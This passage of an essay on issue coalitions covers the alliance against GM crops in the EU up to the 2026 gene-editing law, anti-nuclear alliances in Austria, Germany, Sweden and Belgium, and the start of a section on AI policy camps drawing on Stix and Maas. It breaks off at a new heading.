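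Pesticide makers were the most doubtful members of the alliance. The agricultural economist Wesseler notes that insect-resistant crops reduce pesticide use, which hurts the chemical industry but benefits seed owners. *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (Zilberman, Graff and colleagues, 2015) also traces the resistance to conflicting interests. In the 1990s European firms were strong in farm chemicals but behind Monsanto in GM seed, so slow approvals gave them time to catch up. That would make them bootleggers in Yandle's sense, but the evidence is circumstantial, and the same firms were developing GM crops and publicly lobbying for approvals. Any interest they had in delay had surely gone by 2018, when the German company Bayer bought Monsanto.

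A countryside without GM crops would have satisfied nearly all these partners, so most of their reasons were compatible. But some could also have accepted much less than a ban.

| Partner | Main reason | What might satisfy it without a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental groups | Harm to nature, dislike of industrial farming | Very little |
| Consumer groups | Information and choice | Labels on all GM food |
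| Organic growers | Harvests free of GM material | Labelled seed, and rules that keep crops apart |
| Small farmers | Control of seed, fear of imports | Limits on patents, for the first reason only |
| Retailers | Fear of a boycott | Customers who no longer mind |
| Rural conservatives | Creation, family farms, local control | A national right to refuse the crops |
| Pesticide makers, if they belonged at all | Existing sales | Owning the new seeds |

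The allies' predictions conflicted only over pesticides. Many environmentalists expected GM crops to increase spraying, while a firm that sold insecticides would have expected to lose business. Both may have been right, but about different crops. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies and estimated that GM crops had cut chemical pesticide use by 37 per cent on average, mostly through insect-resistant varieties. American farmers who adopted crops that tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate, however, went on to spray far more of it.

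The partners disagreed more seriously about what should come next. Some governments wanted proper labelling and then approvals, whereas Greenpeace wanted no approvals at all. Greens and organic growers also hoped to phase out synthetic pesticides, which most conservative farmers wanted to keep. In November 2023 conservatives in the European Parliament helped defeat a plan to halve pesticide use. The partners could fight over pesticides without endangering their agreement on GM crops because the EU regulates the two under separate laws.

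### From the moratorium to the 2018 judgment

In January 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved an insect-resistant maize that almost no national government had supported. Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks, and in April about 1.2 million Austrians, a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food and crops. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The Commission could legally have overridden them, but it stopped putting applications to a vote. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004, although it never formally enacted a moratorium.

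The five governments' condition suited every partner for a while. Then in April 2004 the EU began to require labels on food if more than 0.9 per cent of any ingredient was GM. Governments that had asked only for labels and tracing now had them, and the Commission resumed approvals, nearly all of them for imports. Europe's livestock farmers depended on GM soya from the Americas, and the new rules required no label on meat, milk or eggs from animals that had eaten it. The alliance therefore never asked farmers to give up GM feed, which would have cost them more than anything else it could have asked.

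The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay" and that bans in six member countries did not rest on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, or whether the EU's approval system was lawful in itself. The ruling came two years after the moratorium ended, and the alliance lost no important partner because of it. When the Commission tried to make Austria lift its bans, the other governments voted the proposals down in 2005, 2006 and 2009. France, where farmers had sown about 20,000 hectares of MON810 in 2007, banned it in 2008.

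By then the governments were deadlocked. A 2015 directive allowed each government to refuse cultivation on its own land for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, provided it did not contradict the EU's own assessment of environmental risks. Britain and other countries that wanted the crops hoped that hostile governments would then stop obstructing approvals, while the hostile governments wanted bans that would survive a court case. Seventeen of the 28 member states, and four regions in two others, soon opted out. Greenpeace and the Greens thought the legal grounds too weak, but the alliance stayed together. The EU has approved no GM crop for cultivation since, so Britain did not get what it hoped for.

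The Commission proposed a similar opt-out for imported GM food and animal feed, but Parliament rejected it in October 2015 by 577 votes to 75. Farm groups feared for their soya supply, while environmentalists thought that countries without border controls could never enforce such bans.

The alliance's last success came from small farmers. EU law on genetically modified crops had long exempted plants altered by mutagenesis, in which breeders expose plants to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutations. Newer tools such as CRISPR cut DNA at a chosen place, so scientists can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The French small farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other groups argued that these methods should not be exempt. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice agreed that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. Environmentalists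 and organic growers welcomed the judgment. But plant breeders could now complain that the law treated a small change to a plant's own DNA as if it were a foreign gene, and that argument later persuaded some of the alliance's members.

### Why it lasted

The American political scientists Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel offered an early explanation of why Europe regulated GM crops much more strictly than the United States. Just Food summarises some of their factors: a public more hostile to new farm technology, campaign groups that made GM food a priority from the start, and little trust in food safety authorities. In *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, they also argue that Europe had developed a stricter approach to risk in general, while American regulators of GM crops still worked closely with industry, as European regulators had in the 1970s.

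Public fear explains why the policy began better than why it lasted. From 1996 British supermarkets sold a tomato purée labelled as GM, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million tins before the shops dropped it in 1999. So the fear had grown quickly, amid food scandals and campaigning, and was not a fixed feature of European culture. In a 2010 survey for the Commission, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one. By 2019 only 27 per cent of Europeans picked GM ingredients from a list of possible food worries, well behind antibiotic residues and pesticides. The surveys asked different questions, so they do not measure the change precisely, but the rules on the older crops did not loosen as the worry apparently faded.

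A second explanation is that the policy protected European farmers. The economists Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson argued in 2003 that European grain farmers might gain more from keeping out competitors' GM grain than from growing it themselves. American maize exporters did lose nearly all of a European market worth some 200 million dollars a year. But tariffs already protected European maize, and the EU kept importing GM soya, which its own farmers could not supply in nearly the same quantity. This is consistent with the EU relaxing its policy whenever it threatened to raise farmers' costs, but protection doesn't explain why Spanish growers, who compete in the same market, wanted GM seed.

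The approval procedure also favoured delay. National governments vote on each application, and a decision needs a "qualified majority", weighted by population. Since the 2003 rules they have hardly ever reached that majority for or against a GM crop, which leaves the Commission to decide. In February 2014, 19 of 28 governments opposed another insect-resistant maize, 1507, and only five supported it. The opponents still fell short of the majority needed to reject it, so the Commission could have approved the maize, but it never did. The procedure let a minority of governments delay decisions, but delay became a lasting ban on cultivation because the Commission was politically reluctant to approve it, though it approved dozens of GM products for import.

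Retailers' commitments probably did most to keep the policy going once it existed. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and Carrefour followed in 1999. Suppliers then paid for separate storage, testing and certificates, all of which would lose value if GM ingredients became ordinary. The same kind of policy feedback protected airline deregulation. In GMWatch's *Reactions to EU deregulation of "new GMOs"* (2026), VLOG, the German association that awards the "Ohne Gentechnik" ("without genetic engineering") label, estimates that its sector and the organic sector together sold about 36 billion euros' worth of food in Germany in 2025. European Coordination Via Campesina's *Draft regulation on plants obtained by NGTs* (2026) puts the two sectors at 160 billion euros across Europe. These figures come from interested parties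 and don't show how much of the business depends on the law, but even a fraction of it would pay for substantial lobbying.

### The new genomic techniques

After the 2018 judgment, national governments asked the Commission for a study, and the Commission proposed a new law in July 2023. It covers "new genomic techniques" (NGTs), which change a plant's own genes or add genes only from plants it could cross with. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), the final version sorts these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have come from ordinary breeding. Companies can sell them without a risk assessment, and seed bags need a label but food made from the plants does not. Category 2 plants remain under the old GM rules, and governments can still ban their cultivation.

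The "limited" number of genetic changes allowed is quite large. *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* (Meunier, 2026), a critical account from the French campaigning website Inf'OGM, gives the maximum as 40 changes in soya, 80 in maize and 120 in wheat. But the law excludes from category 1 any plant that tolerates herbicides or makes a known insecticide. Most of the original GM crops had these traits, so the exclusion answers one of the environmentalists' oldest complaints and makes it harder for them to argue against a wheat whose only new trait is drought resistance.

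### Who changed sides

When the governments voted in April 2026, Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia opposed the law, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to the Council of the European Union. All five governments that had launched the moratorium in 1999 voted for the law. So did Poland, which had banned GM cultivation in 2013 and which, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts its position on use of new genomic techniques*, brokered the governments' earlier compromise.

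The alliance lost narrowly. Supporters of a law must represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. On recent population figures, the nine governments that withheld support represent about 33.5 per cent. Greece, one of the five governments from 1999, represents another 2.3 per cent. Agence Europe listed it as hesitant in 2025, and if it had abstained with Belgium, the law would have failed.

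The right moved furthest. In Italy the farmers' organisation Coldiretti, for years a fierce opponent of GM crops, campaigned for new genomic techniques (NGTs). In Parliament's debate, Meunier reports, the Italian politician Silvia Sardone said that her group, the right-wing Patriots for Europe, "remain opposed" to GM crops but that NGTs are "entirely different". That position is consistent for somebody who objected to moving genes between species, but less so for somebody who objected to a few foreign companies owning Europe's seed, since the same companies hold most of the new patents. Opponents did not have to say which objection mattered to them as long as both applied to every GM crop.

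Austria's conservative People's Party (ÖVP) ended up on both sides. It leads the government that voted no in April. In *EU öffnet Tür und Tor für Patentierbarkeit auf Saatgut* (2026), the Austrian Greens asked how the supposed farmers' party could vote in Parliament against the interests of Austrian farming.

### Labels, patents and organic farming

Parliament had first tried to answer the alliance's objections in February 2024, when it voted to relax the rules for category 1 NGT plants but keep labels on the food. It also voted to ban patents on all NGT plants, as Wolff explains in *European Parliament addresses thorny issue of plants generated by new genomic techniques*. The European elections that June moved Parliament to the right, and its negotiators gave up both the labels and the patent ban in the final text.

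Labels alone would have satisfied some opponents. In the statements attached to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on plants* (2026), Slovakia's only specific objection was that consumers could not identify category 1 products. Croatia also wanted the right to ban cultivation, and Austria also objected to patents and the missing risk assessments. The food industry split. Friends of the Earth Europe reports that more than 350 food companies from 16 countries asked the EU to keep clear labels. But the industry's main lobby, FoodDrinkEurope, joined Copa-Cogeca, the largest farm lobby, in backing the law, according to Food Ingredients First's *European Parliament adopts deregulation rules and rejects seed patent amendments*.

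Concern about patents brought people into the alliance who did not object to the technology. A small breeder may be glad to use gene editing and still fear that patents will block access to the plants it needs for further breeding. Via Campesina, which speaks for small farmers, worried that companies might sue farmers for growing traditional plants. For example, a company might patent an edited lettuce that resists mildew when a traditional lettuce has the same resistance naturally. If nobody had to publish a method for telling the two apart, the company might sue a farmer who grew the traditional one. Patents were therefore one reason the farmers wanted the plants to be traceable. Supporters of the law answered that companies would not invest without patents, and offered a voluntary code of conduct, a duty to declare relevant patents, and a study of patents' effects. Via Campesina told legislators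 not to waste votes on strengthening the code, because patent holders would have no real obligation to follow it.

Organic farmers received more protection than ordinary small farmers. IFOAM Organics Europe, their association, took credit for the label on seed and for a ban on NGTs in organic farming. Growers will not lose organic status over accidental traces of category 1 plants. The organic movement still did not support the law. Austria asked how organic farmers could follow the ban without labels on products such as animal feed, unless they paid for expensive checks. The makers of "GMO-free" food also fought the law, which raises their costs but gives shoppers who want to avoid the new plants a stronger reason to look for their label.

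In June 2026 some of the old allies tried to reinstate labels, tracing and limits on patents by amendment. Each amendment needed 361 votes, a majority of all 720 seats, including those of absent members. Judging by its place in the text, one amendment would have required companies to supply methods for detecting category 1 plants. It failed by 269 votes to 357, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*.

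| Group | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 42 | 2 |
| Greens | 40 | 4 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 86 | 27 |
| Renew (liberals) | 11 | 59 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 9 | 143 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 21 | 57 |
| Patriots for Europe | 17 | 61 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 22 | 2 |
| No group | 21 | 2 |

The three groups on the left supplied 168 votes for the amendment and the three furthest to the right another 60, so part of the old alliance had survived. If the Conservatives and the Patriots who voted no had voted yes, the amendment would have passed with 387 votes. Parliament approved the law the same day by 431 votes to 201.

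The EU's new law on gene-edited plants took effect on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, and the old rules govern these plants until then. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports two lawsuits against the law, one from the government of Slovakia's populist prime minister, Robert Fico, and one from a German organic seed association and others. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), which represents organic farmers, has urged Vienna to support the Slovak case, and so has ARGE Gentechnik-frei, in *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), on behalf of Austria's GMO-free food producers. Neither lawsuit suspends the law. The law does not cover the older GM crops, including MON810, so the national bans on growing them remain in force.

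## Why did anti-nuclear alliances end differently in different countries?

Twenty years before the campaign against modified crops, European farmers, environmentalists and conservatives campaigned together against nuclear power. They had a harder task, because governments had spent heavily on reactors, some of which were already producing electricity. Austria, Germany, Sweden and Belgium decided to give up nuclear power. Austria and Germany have done so, but Sweden now plans new reactors and the Belgian state is trying to buy the country's old ones.

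| | Austria | Germany | Sweden | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Environmentalists, left-wing groups, conservatives | Wine growers, farmers, church members, radical left, later the Greens | Rural Centre Party, Communists, Christian Democrats | Greens, governing with liberals and socialists |
| Reasons | Safety, or hostility to the chancellor | Harvests, safety, distrust of state and industry | Safety, rural life, distrust of big industry | The Greens' conviction, the others' need for a majority |
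| Decision | Referendum and law in 1978, constitutional ban in 1999 | Law of 2002, loosened in 2010, tightened in 2011 | Advisory referendum in 1980, then a target date of 2010 | Law of 2003 |
| Main tests | Attempts to open the plant, until Chernobyl in 1986 | Fukushima in 2011, gas crisis in 2022 | Change of government in 2006, gas crisis in 2022 | Gas crisis in 2022 |
| December 2026 | No power reactor has ever run | Last three closed in 2023 | Six running, more planned | Two running, state in talks to buy all seven |

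### Austria's unopened plant

The power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna, was ready to start when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, called a referendum on it in 1978. According to *The unique features about the Austrian people’s No to Zwentendorf NPP*, a history by the Austrian anti-nuclear group PLAGE, the plant already had all its permits, and the strongest argument for opening it was that Austria would otherwise waste the money spent on it. *Kreisky may quit over atom poll*, a newspaper report from that November, put the cost at $425 million. The trade unions, industry and the chamber of commerce wanted the plant, while its opponents came from every party, according to *Before the referendum* on the station's website.

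The conservative People's Party had once supported the plant too. Kreisky tried and failed to win over enough of its members to settle the matter in parliament. The House of Austrian History's *1974–1978* describes how the party then became anti-nuclear overnight. When Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost the vote, its members campaigned even harder. Environmentalists who wanted the reactor to stay shut and some conservatives who wanted the chancellor gone could both vote no.

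On 5 November 1978, 50.5 per cent of Austrian voters rejected opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, a majority of about 30,000 out of 3.2 million votes. If 15,000 of those opponents, fewer than one voter in 200, had voted the other way, the plant would have opened.

PLAGE disputes the view that Kreisky's enemies decided the result, citing polling in which the plant's opponents were more likely than its supporters to stay at home. The pollsters thought that most of these absentees were Social Democrats who would rather not vote than defy their party. If so, making the vote a test of loyalty to Kreisky both won and lost votes for the opponents. In the western province of Vorarlberg, a People's Party stronghold, about 84 per cent voted no, and the margin in votes was larger than the national one. But people there had already protested against a reactor planned just over the Swiss border, so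 many probably disliked nuclear power at least as much as they disliked Kreisky.

Kreisky stayed in office, and in May 1979 he won the largest majority of his career. Those who had voted no to bring him down had failed, but by then the policy didn't need their support. In December 1978 parliament had unanimously passed a law against nuclear power stations, so anyone who wanted to open Zwentendorf first had to change the law. Kreisky and his Social Democratic successor kept looking for a way to open it. In 1985 a last attempt in parliament fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed, and the Chernobyl disaster ended such plans the next year. Parliament added the ban to the constitution in 1999, again unanimously. Conservatives who liked nuclear power but not Kreisky might have opened the plant under another chancellor, but Austria did not have a conservative one until 2000.

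### Germany after Wyhl

In February 1975 villagers occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany. Local wine growers feared that steam from the cooling towers would block the sun and make their grapes mouldy. Pastors, students, members of small communist parties and French protesters from across the Rhine joined them. Police cleared the site within days, but about 28,000 people retook it. Hans Filbinger, the state's conservative premier, warned of power cuts without the reactor, but it was never built.

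The growers, many of whom voted for Filbinger's party, were satisfied once the plant was stopped. People who wanted to close every reactor in the country needed an organisation that would keep campaigning after any one site was safe. The Greens, who founded a national party in 1980, became that organisation. They entered the federal government with the Social Democrats in 1998, and phasing out nuclear power was one of their main demands.

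The German government negotiated the terms with the power companies. The 2002 law banned new reactors and capped how much more electricity each existing one could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. In 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition of conservatives and liberals extended the lives of older reactors by eight years and newer ones by fourteen.

Less than five months after that vote, the Fukushima disaster began in Japan. Within days, Merkel ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. That month the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl. Merkel's party had governed the state since 1953. In June 2011 the federal parliament voted 513 to 79 to close all the reactors by the end of 2022, this time on fixed dates. Most of the votes against came from the Left party, which wanted faster closures and a ban in the constitution.

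Germany had three reactors left when Russia cut off its gas in 2022. The liberals in the new coalition wanted to keep them running into 2024, while the Greens wanted to close them more or less on time. Chancellor Olaf Scholz let the reactors run for three and a half extra months, and they shut down on 15 April 2023. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59 per cent of Germans thought the closure was wrong. Blätter's *Nukleare Geopolitik* (2025) recounts how the conservatives took the issue up again in the summer of 2024, ahead of an election. They won the election but had to govern with the Social Democrats, who had passed the original phase-out law.

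The argument over nuclear power continues in Germany. In November 2026 Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported that a group of experts wanted the country to return to it. The federal government also wants a stake in Urenco, a nuclear fuel company partly owned by two German utilities that no longer need it. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) suggests that the government's motives may be partly military.

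### Sweden's three ways of saying yes to a phase-out

Sweden's anti-nuclear campaign had a prime minister on its side. In 1973 the physicist Hannes Alfvén, a Nobel laureate, gave an emotional speech about nuclear power to the congress of the Centre Party, which had begun as a farmers' party. *Opposition to nuclear power*, a history published by the state-owned power company Vattenfall, treats the speech as the turning point. The Centre Party promised to shut every reactor by 1985, and its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister in 1976. His coalition government collapsed two years later because its parties disagreed about nuclear power.

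The Social Democratic leader, Olof Palme, supported nuclear power and had opposed a referendum, but he agreed to one on 4 April 1979, a week after the accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. A study by Löfstedt, quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *April 4, 1979* (2026), attributes the change to his fear of losing anti-nuclear voters to the Centre Party at the next election. The other parties agreed to a referendum within hours.

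Sweden's referendum of March 1980 offered three options, called lines, and each included a phase-out. Line 1, backed by the conservative Moderates, and Line 2, backed by the Social Democrats and Liberals, both promised to end nuclear power as fast as the country's need for electricity, jobs and welfare allowed. Line 2 added public ownership and energy saving. Line 3 would have closed every reactor within ten years, and its supporters included the Centre Party, the Communists and the Christian Democrats. These three parties wanted very different societies, but the closures would have satisfied all of them.

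In Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power, Line 2 won 39.1 per cent of the vote, Line 3 won 38.7 and Line 1 won 18.9, and the remaining ballots were blank (Kireev, *Sweden. Nuclear Power Referendum 1980*). Time added Lines 1 and 2 together and reported that nuclear power had won by 58 per cent to 39. Since all three lines proposed eventually ending nuclear power, it could equally well have reported that 97 per cent had voted to abolish it. The winning wording left later politicians to decide what it required, as the word "feasible" did in the statutes Sunstein describes.

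Some activists blamed their own partners for the defeat. In *Nuclear power resistance in Sweden*, from Peoples' movements and protests, a Swedish activist group complains that the Centre Party and the Communists turned Line 3 into an ordinary election campaign and neglected opponents of nuclear power who supported other parties, whose votes the campaign needed. The complaint seems fair, since only 0.4 percentage points separated the top two lines, though coming first would not have given Line 3 a majority.

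Sweden's parliament decided to finish and use all twelve reactors, then close them by 2010. In 1988 it set dates for the first two closures, which the responsible minister called irrevocable, but it dropped them three years later. Many politicians had grown tired of the subject, according to IAEA Bulletin (1991). In 1997 the Social Democrats, the Centre Party and the former Communists agreed to close the two reactors at Barsebäck, near Copenhagen, and gave up the 2010 deadline. The first closed in 1999 and the second in 2005. The deal was partly a trade of political support, since the Centre Party was also helping the government pass its budgets.

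In May 2006, a few months before an election, the Centre Party left the agreement to settle a common nuclear policy with its partners in the Alliance, a group of four centre-right parties. Its leader, Maud Olofsson, told Swedish Radio that the party had talked about closures "for 35 years, and still we have nuclear power" (The Local, *Centre dumps nuclear deal*, 2006). She also accused the Social Democrats of breaking the deal by cutting energy research and refusing licences for small water-power projects. In June 2010 the centre-right majority voted by 174 to 172 to allow new reactors to replace old ones. The result depended on votes from the Centre Party, which had once brought down its own government over nuclear power.

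The reversal has since gone much further. In 2023 parliament changed its 2040 target from 100% renewable to 100% "fossil-free" electricity. The government wants the equivalent of ten new reactors by 2045, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden* (2026), an industry account. In June 2026 parliament opened more stretches of coast to nuclear plants, and the state became part-owner of a company that plans reactors at Ringhals, according to Regeringskansliet's announcement *Nästa stora steg för ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2026).

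Two weeks before the election of September 2026, the Centre Party tried once more to slow the nuclear expansion by proposing a pause, which the employers' federation called remarkable in Svenskt Näringsliv's *Jacke*. The party campaigned in alliance with the Social Democrats, but their leader also wanted more nuclear power, according to B.T.'s *Svenske statsministerkandidater taler varmt om mere atomkraft* (2026). When that side failed to form a government, the Centre Party joined the centre-right cabinet, whose programme promises to continue the planned expansion, according to Cunnane's *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (2026). The party's leader called the coalition her "third choice", according to Xinhua's *Swedish parliament re-elects Kristersson as PM* (2026). In *Sveket vid högersvängen*, Tovatt (2026) called the prospect a historic betrayal and warned that the financing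 plan could, at worst, cost taxpayers about 1,000 billion kronor.

### Belgium's long deadline

Belgium's phase-out began with a coalition deal. After the 1999 election the liberals and socialists were just short of a majority, so they brought in the Greens, who wanted to close the country's seven reactors. The resulting law of 2003 banned new reactors and limited the existing ones to 40 years, which put the closures between 2015 and 2025. The liberals and socialists got several years in government in return for closures that later governments would have to carry out. In the May 2003 election the Flemish Greens lost all their seats, so the law lost its most committed defenders before any reactor had closed.

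Parliament later postponed the closure of three of the oldest reactors by ten years, through amendments in 2013 and 2015. After Russia invaded Ukraine, a government that again included the Greens agreed to keep the two newest reactors running until 2035.

In May 2025 the Belgian parliament repealed the main provisions of the 2003 law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Act on nuclear energy for industrial electricity production*. Only the Greens voted against the repeal, as Belga's *Belgium abandons nuclear exit plans* reported. Both liberal parties from the original majority supported it, as did the Flemish socialists, who belonged to the new government. The French-speaking socialists abstained.

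The law still led to the closure of five of Belgium's seven reactors. Two of them closed several months after the repeal because their owner, the French company Engie, no longer wanted to run them. The government has since halted the dismantling of the closed reactors, and in April 2026 it began talks with Engie about buying all seven. It has missed two deadlines, and the current one is 12 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared laws to force a sale if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026).

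### What happened if a government did nothing

The four policies differed in what happened if governments took no further action. Austria would remain without nuclear power after 1978, Germany and Belgium would close their reactors on schedule, and Sweden would keep its reactors for as long as their owners wanted to run them. Sweden's 2010 target was not binding, so the alliance there could force a closure only through a new political decision and compensation for the owner, as it did with the two reactors at Barsebäck. The German Greens mostly had to prevent their country's phase-out from being reversed. Owners shut four more Swedish reactors between 2015 and 2020, but for commercial reasons.

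Long deadlines also gave opponents more chances to reverse the policy. There were six national elections between the German law and the last closure, and six between the Belgian law and its repeal. If each election had a one in ten chance of producing a government willing and able to reverse the policy, the policy would survive six elections only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). Germany elected such a government in 2009. Its reversal failed because Fukushima happened before the companies had spent much money on the extra years, which was partly luck.

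Germany and Belgium had similar laws and faced the same gas crisis, and the Greens in both governments could have brought the coalition down. But Belgium still had all seven of its reactors in early 2022, and they produced about half its electricity. Germany had three, which produced about 6 per cent. Keeping them would have helped much less, and the operators had already planned to dismantle them. The German Greens had also grown out of the anti-nuclear movement and would have found a long extension harder to explain to their members. The two explanations are hard to separate with only two countries, but the Belgian Greens gave way when refusing would have meant losing a much larger share of the country's electricity.

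Policy feedback also helped Germany's phase-out last. A law of 2000 guaranteed a fixed price for renewable electricity for twenty years, and many farmers, who had belonged to the alliance since Wyhl, began to earn money from wind turbines, solar panels and biogas. The power companies sued over the 2011 closures and settled in 2021 for about €2.4 billion. When politicians later offered to extend the lives of their reactors, the companies were no longer keen. Swedish supporters of nuclear power are now trying to make their own policy similarly hard to reverse. In June 2026 a government inquiry proposed compensating companies if a political decision closes their reactors (Regeringskansliet, *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas*, 2026).

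Constitutional bans explain less of the difference than they seem to. Austria added a ban to its constitution 21 years after its referendum, when no party wanted nuclear power any more, and an ordinary law had been enough to prevent its use until then. Germany closed its last reactor without a constitutional ban. Austria's ban may matter more in future, since repealing it would take a two-thirds vote in parliament.

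### Climate change and the price of electricity

Climate change gave supporters of nuclear power an argument that the original anti-nuclear partners had not had to answer. This argument divided environmentalists. Finland's Greens endorsed nuclear power in 2022, and the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg said that Germany should not close working reactors if it would burn coal instead, but the Green parties in Germany, Sweden and Belgium still opposed nuclear power. The partners who left the alliances were mostly from the centre and the right, and climate change gave them a respectable reason to do what their allies in government already wanted.

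Climate change had already entered Swedish energy politics between 1974 and 1983, the period that *A Question of Utter Importance* (2021) covers. The Centre Party still kept its anti-nuclear position for another two decades, and changed it when it needed partners on the right.

Prices seem to have shifted public opinion faster. In Sweden the share of people who wanted to use nuclear power in the long term had already grown from 26 per cent in 2017 to 40 per cent in 2021, after the Christian Democrats, once partners in Line 3, campaigned for it. The gas crisis then strengthened the case for nuclear power by raising household electricity bills. Other countries have since reconsidered. Denmark's parliament approved a study of nuclear power after banning it for forty years, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*. In June 2026 the Swiss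 parliament voted to lift the ban on new reactors adopted after Fukushima, though the decision was not yet final, according to Ludwigsburger Kreiszeitung's *Schweiz plant Aufhebung von Neubauverbot für Atomkraftwerke* (2026).

Austria has felt these pressures least. It gets most of its electricity from hydropower, and its only nuclear power plant never ran, so closing it could not raise electricity bills. Many Austrians also regard opposition to nuclear power as part of their national identity, so a politician who questions the ban risks losing support without having a working plant to save.

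### Did fossil-fuel companies pay for it?

Coal and gas companies gained from the closures. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the nuclear output Germany lost after 2011, and that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. Austria replaced its unused reactor at Zwentendorf with a coal-fired power station at nearby Dürnrohr. In July 2026 the German government improved its incentives for new gas plants, at electricity customers' expense, according to ntv's *Koalition ebnet Weg für neue Gaskraftwerke* (2026).

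None of this shows that these companies supported the campaigns, just as Weyerhaeuser's profits did not show that it had invented the danger to the spotted owl. The best-known suspicion in Germany concerns Gerhard Schröder, the chancellor who signed the 2002 law. Shortly after he left office in 2005, he took a post with a company, majority-owned by Gazprom, that was building a gas pipeline from Russia. But his party, the Social Democrats, had adopted a nuclear phase-out as policy in 1986, long before anyone proposed the pipeline. The theory also fits Germany poorly because the largest coal-burning companies owned the reactors too and fought the closures in court. In Austria, organised industry wanted Zwentendorf to open, and Sweden had no large fossil-fuel producers.

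The American evidence is stronger. Robert O. Anderson, who ran the oil company Atlantic Richfield, helped fund the founding of Friends of the Earth, which has opposed nuclear power for most of its history. This is limited evidence that oil interests funded opposition to nuclear power, since Anderson supported conservation more widely and his company worked under contract at the government's nuclear site at Hanford. The Sierra Club, which also opposes nuclear power, took about $26 million from people connected with the gas company Chesapeake Energy between 2007 and 2010, but the money was for its campaign against coal.

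The clearest case is from Pennsylvania, where owners of nuclear plants asked the state for subsidies in the late 2010s. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas industry's main lobby, campaigned openly against the subsidies, as did rival power producers and AARP, which represents older Americans. The gas companies wanted to get rid of a competitor and AARP wanted to keep older people's electricity bills down, but both could publicly oppose a bailout. The legislature did not pass the subsidies, and the remaining reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019.

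## Who wants AI restricted, and for what reasons?

The anti-nuclear alliances grew unplanned out of disputes over particular reactors. For AI, Stix and Maas proposed an alliance in advance in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They thought people who study AI policy were splitting into two groups, one worried about existing harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and the other about what much more capable systems might do later, up to ending human life. They doubted that either group would soon persuade the other, and suggested an incompletely theorized agreement of the kind Sunstein describes, in which both groups would back the same policies for their own reasons.

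They expected disunity to be harmful. Policymakers who watch experts quarrel may treat them as rival interest groups, and a public feud in the early 2000s reduced nanotechnology to a caricature. The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems stuck to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

Stix and Maas sketched four areas where people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term risks might agree. Both groups might want researchers to be more careful about publishing work that others could misuse, the first because of fraud and misinformation, the second because openly developed advanced AI might be dangerous. Both had already campaigned for international rules on military AI, and both had reason to protect public debate from disinformation. They might also agree to limit tools that let governments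 or companies monitor people and steer their beliefs. The first group would see these limits as a defence against surveillance, while the second feared that some future regime could use the same tools to make its values permanent. These reasons are compatible because a rule that worked would satisfy both groups.

Stix and Maas also gave three warnings about such an agreement. It could be brittle, because partners who have never examined their disagreement don't know which future question will break it. It is a stopgap, and a hasty deal on one policy might cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another. And the partners might settle on a vague statement such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" when they should name the tests a product must pass. They would then have neither argued out their principles nor obtained a policy, which Stix and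 Maas called the worst of both worlds.

The two groups seem never to have made a general pact. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Several leading AI ethics researchers replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored people whom existing systems were already harming. Gage, in *AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics updated in September 2026, still describes the two camps as competing for regulators' attention. The coalition that did form is much wider than the one Stix and Maas had in mind, and most of its members aren't scholars.

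### The camps and their reasons

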